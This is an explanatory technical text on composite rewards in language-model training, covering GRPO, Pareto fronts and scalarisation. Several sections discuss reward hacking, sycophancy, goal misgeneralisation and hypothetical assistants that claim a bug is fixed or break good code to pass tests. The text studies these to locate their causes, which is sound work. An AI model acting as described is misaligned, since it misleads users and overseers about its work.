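# Locating misaligned goals in composite reward systems

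## Composite rewards and the places where a misaligned tendency can come from

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then adjust it in post-training so that it answers questions, writes code or operates software as they intend. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, some procedure gives each one a score, called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward seldom measures a single quality. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that developers may want to reward style, consistency or the length of an answer as well as correctness. Because the training method needs one number, developers combine the separate scores into a composite reward, and each of those scores is called a reward term.

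Sometimes a trained model has a tendency that nobody intended, such as flattering users or reporting success when it failed. The cause may be one faulty reward term, the way the terms combine, or something the model picked up in training that no term rewarded. The fix depends on the cause, since rebuilding a term does not correct a bad weighting between terms.

### How a score trains a model

The model being trained is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in every situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a simpler setup for language models, in which the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the score normally arrives once, at the end. That single score doesn't show which sentence earned it.

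A program can score some responses, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing a result with the known answer. Helpfulness and tone have no such test, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for them. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the preference model (many papers say "reward model"), learns to predict these choices and can then score any new response. The policy is trained to increase that score. In some systems, an AI judge replaces the people. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that human feedback, AI feedback and program checks share the weakness of compressing what developers want into something narrower.

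Training on a score alone can pull the policy far from the competent model it started as. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[R(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $R$ the reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows when the policy favours text to which the starting model gave little probability. The constant $\beta$ sets the price. Lambert derives the policy that would solve this problem perfectly:

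$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so the ideal policy keeps the relative odds they had in the starting model. A habit that the reward ignores can therefore pass through training unchanged, which matters when tracing where a habit came from.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used way of carrying out the updates. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses (64 in that paper), and the reward function scores them all. Each response then receives an advantage, which measures how far it stands above or below its own group:

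$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token, or word fragment, in the response gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces incidental features of responses with a positive advantage. The KL penalty is a separate term in the training loss, not part of $r_i$.

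Suppose $r_i$ is a composite reward that gives one point for a right answer and one for the required layout. Of four responses, one has both, one has only the right answer, one has only the layout, and one has neither. Their totals are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The two middle responses get the same advantage, although only one solved the problem. A team that logged only the totals could not tell them apart afterwards.

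### From several terms to one number

In general form, a composite reward with $K$ terms is

$$R(x,y) = f\big(r_1(x,y),\dots,r_K(x,y)\big)$$

where $f$ is the aggregation rule. The commonest rule is a weighted sum with fixed weights, $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$, which the optimisation literature calls linear scalarisation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a project on agents that research a question and write a report, has a typical one:

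$$R = 0.5\,R_{\mathrm{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\mathrm{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\mathrm{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\mathrm{search}}$$

The last two terms cover citation quality and the use of search tools. The rubric term is itself a composite. A language model grades the report from 0 to 4 on each criterion in a list, and the term is the weighted mean of those grades. Something can therefore go wrong in the weights on the criteria as well as in the weights on the terms.

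Other composite rewards use a minimum or a gate. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) takes the minimum of three yes-or-no scores, for format, length and diversity, so a response earns 1 only if it passes all three. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, uses a gate. A run that hits the token limit before it finishes gets −0.5. A finished run gets its rubric score, minus 0.6 if its final response contains no reasoning. A finished run with no reasoning in its final response and a rubric score below 0.1 therefore earns less than a run that never finishes. This may be harmless in practice, but it results from how the terms combine, so reading them one at a time would not reveal it.

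*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat models of that year, describes separate preference models for helpfulness and safety. Meta's researchers thought a single model would struggle with the tension between helping and refusing. The reward was the safety score if the prompt had a safety tag or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's test set, the threshold caught 55 per cent of unsafe responses. If an unsafe response to an untagged prompt had a safety score of 0.15 or higher, its reward was the helpfulness score alone.

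Reasoning models began with simpler reward sums, and DeepSeek added terms to its own one at a time as it observed defects. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reward combined an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. DeepSeek did not use preference models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. R1-Zero then mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward term equal to the share of words in the target language. In a trial on a smaller model, this term kept the language consistent but slightly lowered the coding score. A later stage of R1's training added preference models for helpfulness and safety on general prompts.

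OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered its users, describes a reward that combines several signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the company's published rules for model behaviour. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, but the post does not give the weights.

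### When the reward rises and the result gets worse

Developers cannot write down everything they want, so the reward they train on is a stand-in, or proxy, for an intended reward that exists only in their heads. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of how the two can part. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for a policy's average score on the intended reward and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average score on the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

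$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The proxy reward and the intended reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, so a change of policy that raises the proxy reward can lower the intended one.

In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy reward leaves out only the kitchen, it never ranks two outcomes in the opposite order from the owner. If it counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. Whether leaving out terms is safe therefore depends on how much the missing terms add up to.

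The definition is strict. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when all stochastic policies are allowed, two rewards can avoid reversal only if they are equivalent or one of them is constant. Almost every composite reward is therefore hackable in this sense, and proving that a particular one is hackable doesn't help locate a misaligned goal. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what an investigator can observe. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the intended reward on the behaviour of some base policy. As restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), hacking occurs if the best policy by the proxy does worse on the intended reward than the base policy. Both definitions require a measure of quality from outside the reward. In what follows, reward hacking means raising the training reward while doing worse on what the designers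 wanted.

DeepSeek-R1 reports that when the helpfulness preference model was in use, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. Rewards computed by a program can also go wrong. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about small training runs with program-checked rewards, Verma (2026) warns that when the reward is a weighted sum, a model can earn the easy terms and neglect correctness. In one of the book's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy dropped.

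The usual problem with preference models is overoptimisation, in which the preference model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure rises at first and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models of the GPT-3 generation and a large "gold" preference model in place of people. They trained other preference models, most of them far smaller, on the gold model's choices, trained policies against those, and graded the results with the gold model. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed $d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, so the score rose, peaked and then fell. A KL penalty acted only like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they cautioned that this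 might depend on their settings. Lambert separates overoptimisation from overfitting. An overoptimised model does earn higher scores on prompts it has never seen, so testing it on new prompts with the same preference model will not reveal the problem.

### Five faults that can produce the same habit

If a coding assistant tells users a bug is fixed when it has not run the code, at least five different faults could be the cause.

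A single term in a composite reward may reward the misaligned behaviour. Suppose the people who supplied the preference data read the assistant's messages but never ran its code. They preferred "Fixed, everything works now" to "I could not confirm the fix", and the preference model learned to score messages the same way. Even if the preference model were the only term in the reward, the false claim that everything works would score higher.

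A misaligned tendency can also come from the weights or the aggregation rule, even when every term measures what it should. Suppose the reward is 0.2 × honesty + 0.3 × friendliness + 0.2 × brevity. An honest admission scores 1, 0.4 and 0.5 on the three terms, for a total of 0.42. A short, cheerful falsehood scores 0, 0.9 and 1, for a total of 0.47, so it gets the higher reward. With an honesty weight of 0.3, the honest admission scores higher, 0.52 to 0.47.

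The reward may have no term that measures what matters. For example, it may score the code, the layout and the length, while nothing compares the assistant's message with what it actually did. True and false messages of equal length then earn the same reward, so the reward does not shift the odds of each that the policy inherited from the starting model. One could describe the missing term as having a weight of zero, but it takes much more work to fix, because a team can raise the weight of an existing term in a minute, while somebody has to work out how to measure a missing one.

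Training can also fail to optimise a sound reward. For example, the reward might include a large bonus for honesty, but the starting model almost never admits doubt. If all sixteen responses in a GRPO group make the same false claim and get the same honesty score, the honesty term doesn't favour any of them over the others. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often produces policies that are far from optimal, so their definition does not assume an optimal policy.

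The remaining possibility is that the model learned to make confident false statements in a card game it also trained on, where bluffing rightly earns points, and that this habit spread to its bug reports. In that case, examining the coding reward would not reveal the source. Wang and colleagues collect evidence that shortcuts learned in one setting can lead to deception and the gaming of oversight in others.

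Real cases may combine these sources. For example, a brevity term may amplify a habit the starting model already had. Lambert lists several kinds of error, including a preference model that cannot fit people's preferences, one that overfits its data, and poor optimisation of the policy. Lambert considers it an open question which of these cause the familiar failures of chat models.

### Misaligned rewards and misaligned goals

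A reward function is misaligned if it ranks worse behaviour above better behaviour, whether or not anyone trains a model on it. Researchers can test for this by scoring responses whose quality people have judged independently of the reward. They compute each term and the total for every response, then look for pairs in which the worse response scores higher.

A misaligned goal is a property of the trained model. "Goal" here means an outcome that the model's behaviour keeps bringing about across many situations, even when the route to it changes. The reward function is normally absent once the model is in use, and only its effects on the network's parameters remain. A flawed reward may not produce a misaligned goal, because training stopped early or the policy never found the flaw.

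A misaligned goal can also arise when the reward makes no mistakes. If a model learned to code only on tasks with accurate tests, code passed the tests exactly when it worked, so the reward scored every response correctly. Yet it could not distinguish a model that aims at working code from one that aims at passing tests. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when the model learns the second aim. To detect it, an investigator has to build a situation in which the two aims conflict, such as a task with an incorrect test, and see whether the model breaks good code to pass. A single such result might be a slip. The evidence for a goal is stronger if the behaviour recurs with different wording, tools and kinds of test, and if the starting model did not already show it.

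Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the terms "synonymous or closely related" to reward hacking, but distinguishing the two helps when tracing a cause. If the model is hacking its reward, the training reward should score the bad responses highly. If a goal has misgeneralised, the reward may score them poorly, or may never have been applied to anything like them. Running the original reward over the bad responses is therefore an easy early check, though neither result is conclusive. A high score is compatible with a habit that predates the training, and with a low score, the training may still have rewarded a related behaviour from which this one spread.

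## What a weighted sum of rewards can and cannot select

If every reward term scores responses sensibly but the trained model still flatters its users, an investigator may suspect the weights. To tell whether they are at fault, the investigator first needs to know which policies a weighted sum can favour under at least one choice of weights. Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps the terms separate instead of adding them up at the start, has largely settled that question, although papers on language models often misstate the answer.

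### Scoring a policy on every term

The usual model is the multi-objective Markov decision process, which Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, set out in full. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The reward $\mathbf{r}_t$ at each step is a vector with one entry per term. A policy $\pi$ therefore has a vector of returns:

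$$\mathbf{V}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{r}_t\Big] = \big(V_1(\pi),\dots,V_K(\pi)\big)$$

For a language model scored once per response, there is only one step. $V_k(\pi)$ is then the policy's average score on term $k$.

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every term and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it, and the returns of all the Pareto-optimal policies make up the Pareto front. A policy can therefore stop being Pareto optimal when more policies become available.

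A policy is weakly Pareto optimal if no available policy beats it on every term. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five actions, one of which scores 0.8 and 0.2 on two terms while another scores 0.8 and 0.7. The first action is weakly Pareto optimal because no other action beats it on both terms, but there is no reason to choose it over the second.

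The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The optimum of a weighted sum always lies on the edge of this region.

### Why a dominated policy is never the optimum

Suppose the weights $w_k$ are all positive and the policy $\pi$ maximizes $\sum_k w_k V_k(\pi)$. If some available policy $\pi'$ dominated $\pi$, then $w_k V_k(\pi')$ would be at least $w_k V_k(\pi)$ for every term and larger for at least one. The total for $\pi'$ would then be higher, which contradicts the choice of $\pi$. Every optimum is therefore Pareto optimal. If one of the weights is zero, a policy can do badly on that term without lowering the total, so an optimum is guaranteed only to be weakly Pareto optimal.

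Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves this for any class of policies, including those that one particular network can represent. An investigator can use this result as a test. If the same network can represent a policy that scores at least as well as the trained model on every term and better on one, the trained model is not optimal for any positive weights. An unlucky choice of weights therefore cannot fully explain the model's shortfall. Training may have stalled short of the optimum, or the reward may have included something besides the listed terms, such as a KL penalty. A policy can score worse on every listed term and still have a higher total reward because it stayed closer to the starting model, so a fair comparison includes the penalty as another term.

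Passing the test proves little. If a preference model rewards flattery, a flattering policy can be Pareto optimal on the terms as they stand.

The test also does not carry over to every aggregation rule. Grand-Clément gives a case in which policies with returns (1, 1) and (1, 2) are both optimal when the rule takes the minimum return, although the second dominates the first. Likewise, under the role-playing models' minimum rule, a single response that fails on format gets no reward for having the right length.

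### Three policies and a coin flip

Suppose a model has three possible policies and two reward terms, helpfulness and safety. Policy A scores (10, 0), policy B scores (0, 10), and policy C, a compromise, scores (4, 4). None of them dominates another, so if the model must use a single policy rather than a mix, all three are Pareto optimal.

Suppose option A scores 10 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 on both. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, the totals are $10w$ for A, $10(1-w)$ for B and 4 for C. Either A or B always totals at least 5, so no weights select C. Someone could still reasonably prefer C. Roijers and colleagues describe the owner of a mining company who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner prefers the poorer site because it partly satisfies two groups of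 clients. There may be no weighted sum of the two quantities that ranks that site first.

If the model flips a coin to choose between A and B, its average scores are (5, 5), which dominate C. So once policies may randomise, C is no longer on the front, and the weighted sum correctly excluded it. When the decision is repeated, alternating between actions can have the same effect without randomising. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from 1982 in which three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. A policy that alternates between the first two dominates the policy that always takes the third, provided $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

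The example generalises. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the returns of stationary stochastic policies (which choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state) form a convex set, and concluded that linear scalarisation can reach any point on the Pareto front. Qiu and colleagues gave a more precise result for finite problems. They showed that when policies may be stochastic, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it is optimal for some choice of positive weights. Every such optimum is still Pareto optimal when policies must be deterministic, but some Pareto-optimal policies, like C, are then not optimal for any weights.

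A policy's return on each reward term is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of how often the pair occurs under the policy times its reward. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. Returns are linear in the frequencies, so the possible returns also form a polytope, and deterministic policies achieve the returns at its corners. At any point on the Pareto front, a plane can touch this polytope without cutting into it, and the direction perpendicular to the plane gives weights for which that point maximises the weighted sum. Grand-Clément's proof requires actions to have the same consequences whichever term is used to score them. Composite rewards meet this condition because all the terms score the same text.

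Even when a weighted sum can reach a policy, training may not return it. With equal weights, A, B and every mixture of the two have a total of 5, so the even mixture is optimal but scores no higher than always choosing A. Qiu and colleagues consider this a serious practical weakness, because one set of weights can give every point on a face of the front the same total, and training may end at any of them. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, work through the same problem with the payoffs (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). A standard solver with equal weights returns one of the two extreme policies, which scores zero on one of the terms, although an even mixture of the two would score 1.5 per step on both.

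Their remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading probability over several actions. With a bonus of strength $\alpha$, the optimal policy in the helpfulness and safety example chooses A and B with probability $1/(2+e^{-1/\alpha})$ each. At $\alpha = 0.5$ that is 47 per cent each, with 6 per cent left for C. Lu, Herman and Yu likewise traced linear scalarisation's poor performance in practice to a problem they could solve by adding strongly concave terms to the reward. In language-model training, the KL penalty breaks ties in a similar way.

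### Do weighted sums miss part of the front in language models?

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, write that linear scalarisation with fixed weights "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". *One Model for All* (2026) and *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) make much the same point. The statement is correct, because no weights can select the points in a non-convex part of a front. But language models sample their responses, and the front is convex over the full class of stochastic policies. The survey by Roijers and colleagues, which Lu, Wang and colleagues cite for the limitation, also proves that mixing the optima of weighted sums is enough to build the whole front when stochastic policies are allowed.

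A developer can run a model deterministically by always taking the most probable next token. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, point out that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or ease of interpretation, and that the front may then have concave regions. These regions matter when one looks at a single prompt or very few. They matter less for average scores over many prompts, because a deterministic model that answers half of its prompts like A and the other half like B also averages (5, 5).

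Lu, Wang and colleagues' second argument is that the mapping from a network's parameters to its average scores is not convex, and a given network cannot represent every policy. As a result, the front can actually curve inward in places. Consider a crude model that writes two sentences and makes each one warm with the same probability $p$, independently. One reward term gives 10 if both sentences are warm, and the other gives 10 if neither is. The average scores are $10p^2$ and $10(1-p)^2$, so $p = 0.5$ gives (2.5, 2.5). No other value of $p$ dominates this, but every weighted sum is highest at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. At $p = 0.5$, a model that could make its second sentence match its first would reach (5, 5).

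Language models condition each word on the words before it, so they can avoid this failure. The theorems about the full policy class don't settle whether large networks have other dents that matter in the set of rewards they can achieve, so that question has to be tested empirically. A developer who found such a dent could fill it by choosing at random which of two trained models to serve.

The optimiser narrows the selection further, because gradient methods for several objectives normally guarantee only Pareto stationarity, meaning that no small change to the parameters would improve all the terms at once. A better policy may still exist further away. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) and *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) both target Pareto stationarity. *A Tale of Two Problems*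 (2026) reports that weighted sums explored the Pareto front irregularly in a language-model alignment task, and attributes this to the non-convexity of networks with billions of parameters.

The experiments of Lu, Wang and colleagues fit this reading better than they fit the theorem. The team trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. One of their methods raises the reward whenever a new checkpoint extends the front found so far. Starting from weights that favoured accuracy, this method reached 85.0 per cent accuracy, an average length of 619 tokens and a clarity score of 0.970, compared with 83.2 per cent, 701 tokens and 0.962 with fixed weights. With equal weights, clarity rose from 0.935 to 0.955 but accuracy fell from 83.2 to 82.5 per cent. These figures are averages over the best checkpoints of each run, so they do not compare single policies.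 Still, if the same network can do better on every term, the run with fixed weights had not reached the optimum of its own weighted sum. The gain is evidence that fixed weights trained the model less well, but it does not show whether they could have selected the better policy.

### When good averages hide bad responses

The coin flip between A and B has better averages than C, but each user receives only one answer at a time, so half get a helpful but unsafe answer and half get a safe but useless one. Roijers and colleagues raise the same objection in medicine, where choosing a patient's treatment by coin flip may be inappropriate.

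Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, separate two ways of judging a policy with a function $u$ that turns a vector of scores into one number. The scalarised expected return averages first and applies $u$ afterwards. The expected scalarised return applies $u$ to each run and then averages:

$$\text{SER} = u\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\Big]\Big), \qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[u\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\Big)\Big]$$

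A policy's average weighted sum of rewards equals the weighted sum of its average rewards. If the rewards are combined by taking their minimum instead, the average of the minimum and the minimum of the averages can rank policies in opposite orders.

| Policy | Average scores | Equal-weight sum | Minimum of the averages (SER) | Average of the minimum (ESR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
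| B | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip between A and B | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Chouaki and colleagues recommend the expected scalarised return when a policy runs only once or must behave acceptably every time, as with a rescue robot. This criterion penalises policies that favour one objective on some runs and another on others.

Most composite rewards for language models already work this way, since the training code applies the aggregation rule to each response and then averages the results. A minimum or a gate over the terms can therefore select C, which no weighted sum can. This becomes harder in tasks with rewards at many steps. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) handles such tasks by making the policy depend on the time and the reward accumulated so far. A reward computed once on a finished response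 avoids that complication.

An investigator therefore needs every term's score on each response, not just each term's average. A model that scores (5, 5) on every response has the same averages as one that alternates between (10, 0) and (0, 10).

### Small changes in weight can switch the policy

In a problem with finitely many states and actions there are finitely many stationary deterministic policies, and for any weights at least one of them is optimal. The best achievable total is therefore

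$$V^*(\mathbf{w}) = \max_{\pi}\; \sum_k w_k V_k(\pi)$$

with the maximum taken over a finite list. Each policy's total is linear in the weights, and the maximum of finitely many linear functions is convex and piecewise linear. Park and colleagues prove this for the optimal value in every state.

Within each linear piece, the same policy stays optimal, so adjusting the weights does not change behaviour. At a kink, the optimal policy changes. In the example with A, B and C, the optimal total is the larger of $10w$ and $10(1-w)$. The optimum is B at $w = 0.49$ and A at $w = 0.51$, and the scores on the terms change from (0, 10) to (10, 0). The total is 5.1 in both cases, so a team that watched only the total would not see the change.

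If C scored (6, 6) instead of (4, 4), it would be the optimum for every $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. A team that moved the weight from 0.45 to 0.55 would see no difference and might conclude that the weights hardly matter, but moving it just past 0.6 would stop C from being the optimum. The same kind of switch occurs with the coding assistant that claimed to have fixed a bug. With friendliness weighted at 0.3 and brevity at 0.2, the cheerful falsehood scores higher than the honest admission when the weight on honesty is below 0.25, and lower when it is above 0.25.

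The policies on either side of a kink may differ very little in what they do. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, in problems that measure long-run average cost, a policy that randomises in at most one state can reach any point between two neighbouring corners of the front. Changing the action in a single state can thus change the scores by a large amount.

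With real prompts, the switch happens at a different weight for each prompt, so average behaviour over a broad test set may drift smoothly while the answers to one kind of request switch abruptly from one way of answering to another. The KL penalty also makes each switch more gradual, because it makes the optimal probabilities vary continuously with the weights.

### Chebyshev scalarisation

Weighted sums reward any gain in proportion to its weight, however badly the other terms are doing. Chebyshev scalarisation looks at the term that has fallen furthest behind. Let $V_k^*$ be the best achievable return on term $k$ alone, and let $\iota$ be a small positive constant. Qiu and colleagues define

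$$\text{TCH}_{\boldsymbol\lambda}(\pi) = \max_{k}\; \lambda_k\big(V_k^* + \iota - V_k(\pi)\big)$$

and choose the policy that makes this quantity as small as possible. The weights $\lambda_k$ are positive and add up to one.

In the three-policy example, the best score on each reward is 10. With equal weights and $\iota$ close to zero, A and B each have a worst weighted shortfall of 5, and C has one of 3. Chebyshev scalarisation therefore selects C if the model has to choose a single way of answering. If the model may randomise, it selects the coin flip between A and B, which has a worst weighted shortfall of 2.5. Changing the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 selects a mixture that chooses A 80 per cent of the time and averages (8, 2). Different weights can thus select individual points along the edge between A and B, while a weighted sum can only tie them.

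Qiu and colleagues prove that the solutions across all positive weights are exactly the weakly Pareto-optimal policies, and that a solution is Pareto optimal if it is the only one for its weights. A policy that is only weakly Pareto optimal may miss an improvement on any term other than the worst, even if that improvement would not worsen any other term. A common variant, which Roijers and colleagues describe, excludes such policies by adding a small multiple of the sum of all the shortfalls.

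Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé (2013), in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, brought Chebyshev scalarisation into reinforcement learning. One of their tests was a game in which a submarine looks for treasure, with more valuable treasures lying further away. The front between time and treasure is entirely concave. The policies found with Chebyshev scalarisation dominated an average area of 938, measured from a fixed reference point, compared with 762 for weighted sums. Röpke and colleagues note that this work offered no theoretical guarantees and covered only discrete settings.

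A rule that can select more policies than a weighted sum in theory may still train worse. The Chebyshev quantity is awkward to train on because the maximum has sharp corners. Qiu and colleagues handle this by alternately updating the policy and a second set of weights, which move towards the term with the largest weighted shortfall. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-objective policies, found a smoothed version more robust than weighted sums on non-convex fronts, but still limited when the front also had gaps. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports failed attempts to use nonlinear scalarisations with PPO, a common training algorithm, including one fix that made the updates too noisy.

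### Which goals a single scalar reward can express

Much of reinforcement learning rests on what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, worked out when this holds for goals that combine several rewards. They define a multi-objective goal as any rule that ranks all policies using only their average returns $V_1,\dots,V_K$. They then ask whether some scalar reward, depending only on the current state and action, ranks all policies in the same order. Their theorem is that if any such reward exists, then one exists of the form

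$$R(s,a) = \sum_k w_k R_k(s,a)$$

for some real numbers $w_k$. The rule therefore has to be equivalent to a weighted sum. The result resembles a theorem about social choice that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, in which the preferences of a group have to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

Ranked by their worst average score, policies A and B come last with 0, C has 4, and a coin flip between A and B has 5. Any scalar reward gives the coin flip the average of what it gives A and B. If A and B are both below C, the coin flip must be too, so no scalar reward can reproduce this ranking.

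Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to several rules that developers might want. Ranking policies by their worst term fails unless one term is never higher than any of the others, in which case it is the only one that counts. Strict priority, in which a second term only breaks ties in the first, fails whenever at least two of the rewards really differ. The rule "raise safety to a given level, then maximise helpfulness" also fails, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy already meets the level or none can exceed it. Adding a safety term with a large weight therefore does not impose a minimum level of safety, because a large enough gain in helpfulness will still outweigh a loss of safety.

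The theorem concerns rules applied to average returns, so it does not rule out a minimum or a gate computed on each response. Those are ordinary scalar rewards, but they rank policies by their typical response rather than their average returns.

Skalse and Abate's standard is also demanding because the reward must rank all policies correctly, not just put the right one at the top. They show that for any stationary deterministic policy, some scalar reward meets the weaker standard of making that policy optimal. A developer could obtain C by rewarding C-like answers directly, though not by reweighting helpfulness and safety. Skalse and Abate prefer the stronger standard because training in complex environments seldom finds the optimum, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training produces.

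## Combining several preference models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Training on a single preference model can severely degrade the qualities it does not measure. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Mistral-7B on a helpfulness model alone. Its helpfulness score rose from 2.33 to 9.52, but its harmlessness score fell from 1.78 to −11.77. When they trained it on safety alone, harmlessness rose to 13.05 and helpfulness fell to −7.21. Developers therefore train on several preference models at once. According to *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026), they still mostly do so by adding up the scores with fixed weights or by adjusting conflicting gradients.

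A policy's behaviour is easiest to trace to individual preference models when the reward is a weighted sum of their scores with a KL penalty, because we can calculate exactly how far each model shifts the optimal policy towards one response over another.

### How each preference model moves the odds

Write $r_i$ for the score from preference model $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight. With the weighted sum as the reward, Lambert's formula for the ideal policy becomes the following, where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

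$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

To prove that this policy is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the total score, which gives $\sum_i w_i r_i = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Putting this into the training objective, the average total score minus the KL penalty, turns it into

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

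Only the second part depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

To compare two responses $y_1$ and $y_0$, divide the formula for one by the formula for the other. $Z(x)$ cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio, called the log-odds, is

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_0\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_0\mid x)} + \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\beta}\big[r_i(x,y_1) - r_i(x,y_0)\big]$$

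Each preference model adds an amount to the log-odds that doesn't depend on the other models. An investigator can score a flattering answer and a plain answer to the same prompt with every model, and see which models score the flattering answer higher and by how much.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The starting model is equally likely to give a candid answer or an agreeable one, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The primary preference model scores the candid answer 1 and the agreeable one 0. The developers add a second model, trained on user feedback, that gives the opposite scores, and change the weights from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.4). The table gives the log-odds of the agreeable answer before and after the change, and in two cases where the developers make only half of the change.

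| Weights | From the primary model | From the user-feedback model | Log-odds of the agreeable answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0.005% |
| (0.6, 0) | −6 | 0 | −6 | 0.25% |
| (1, 0.4) | −10 | +4 | −6 | 0.25% |
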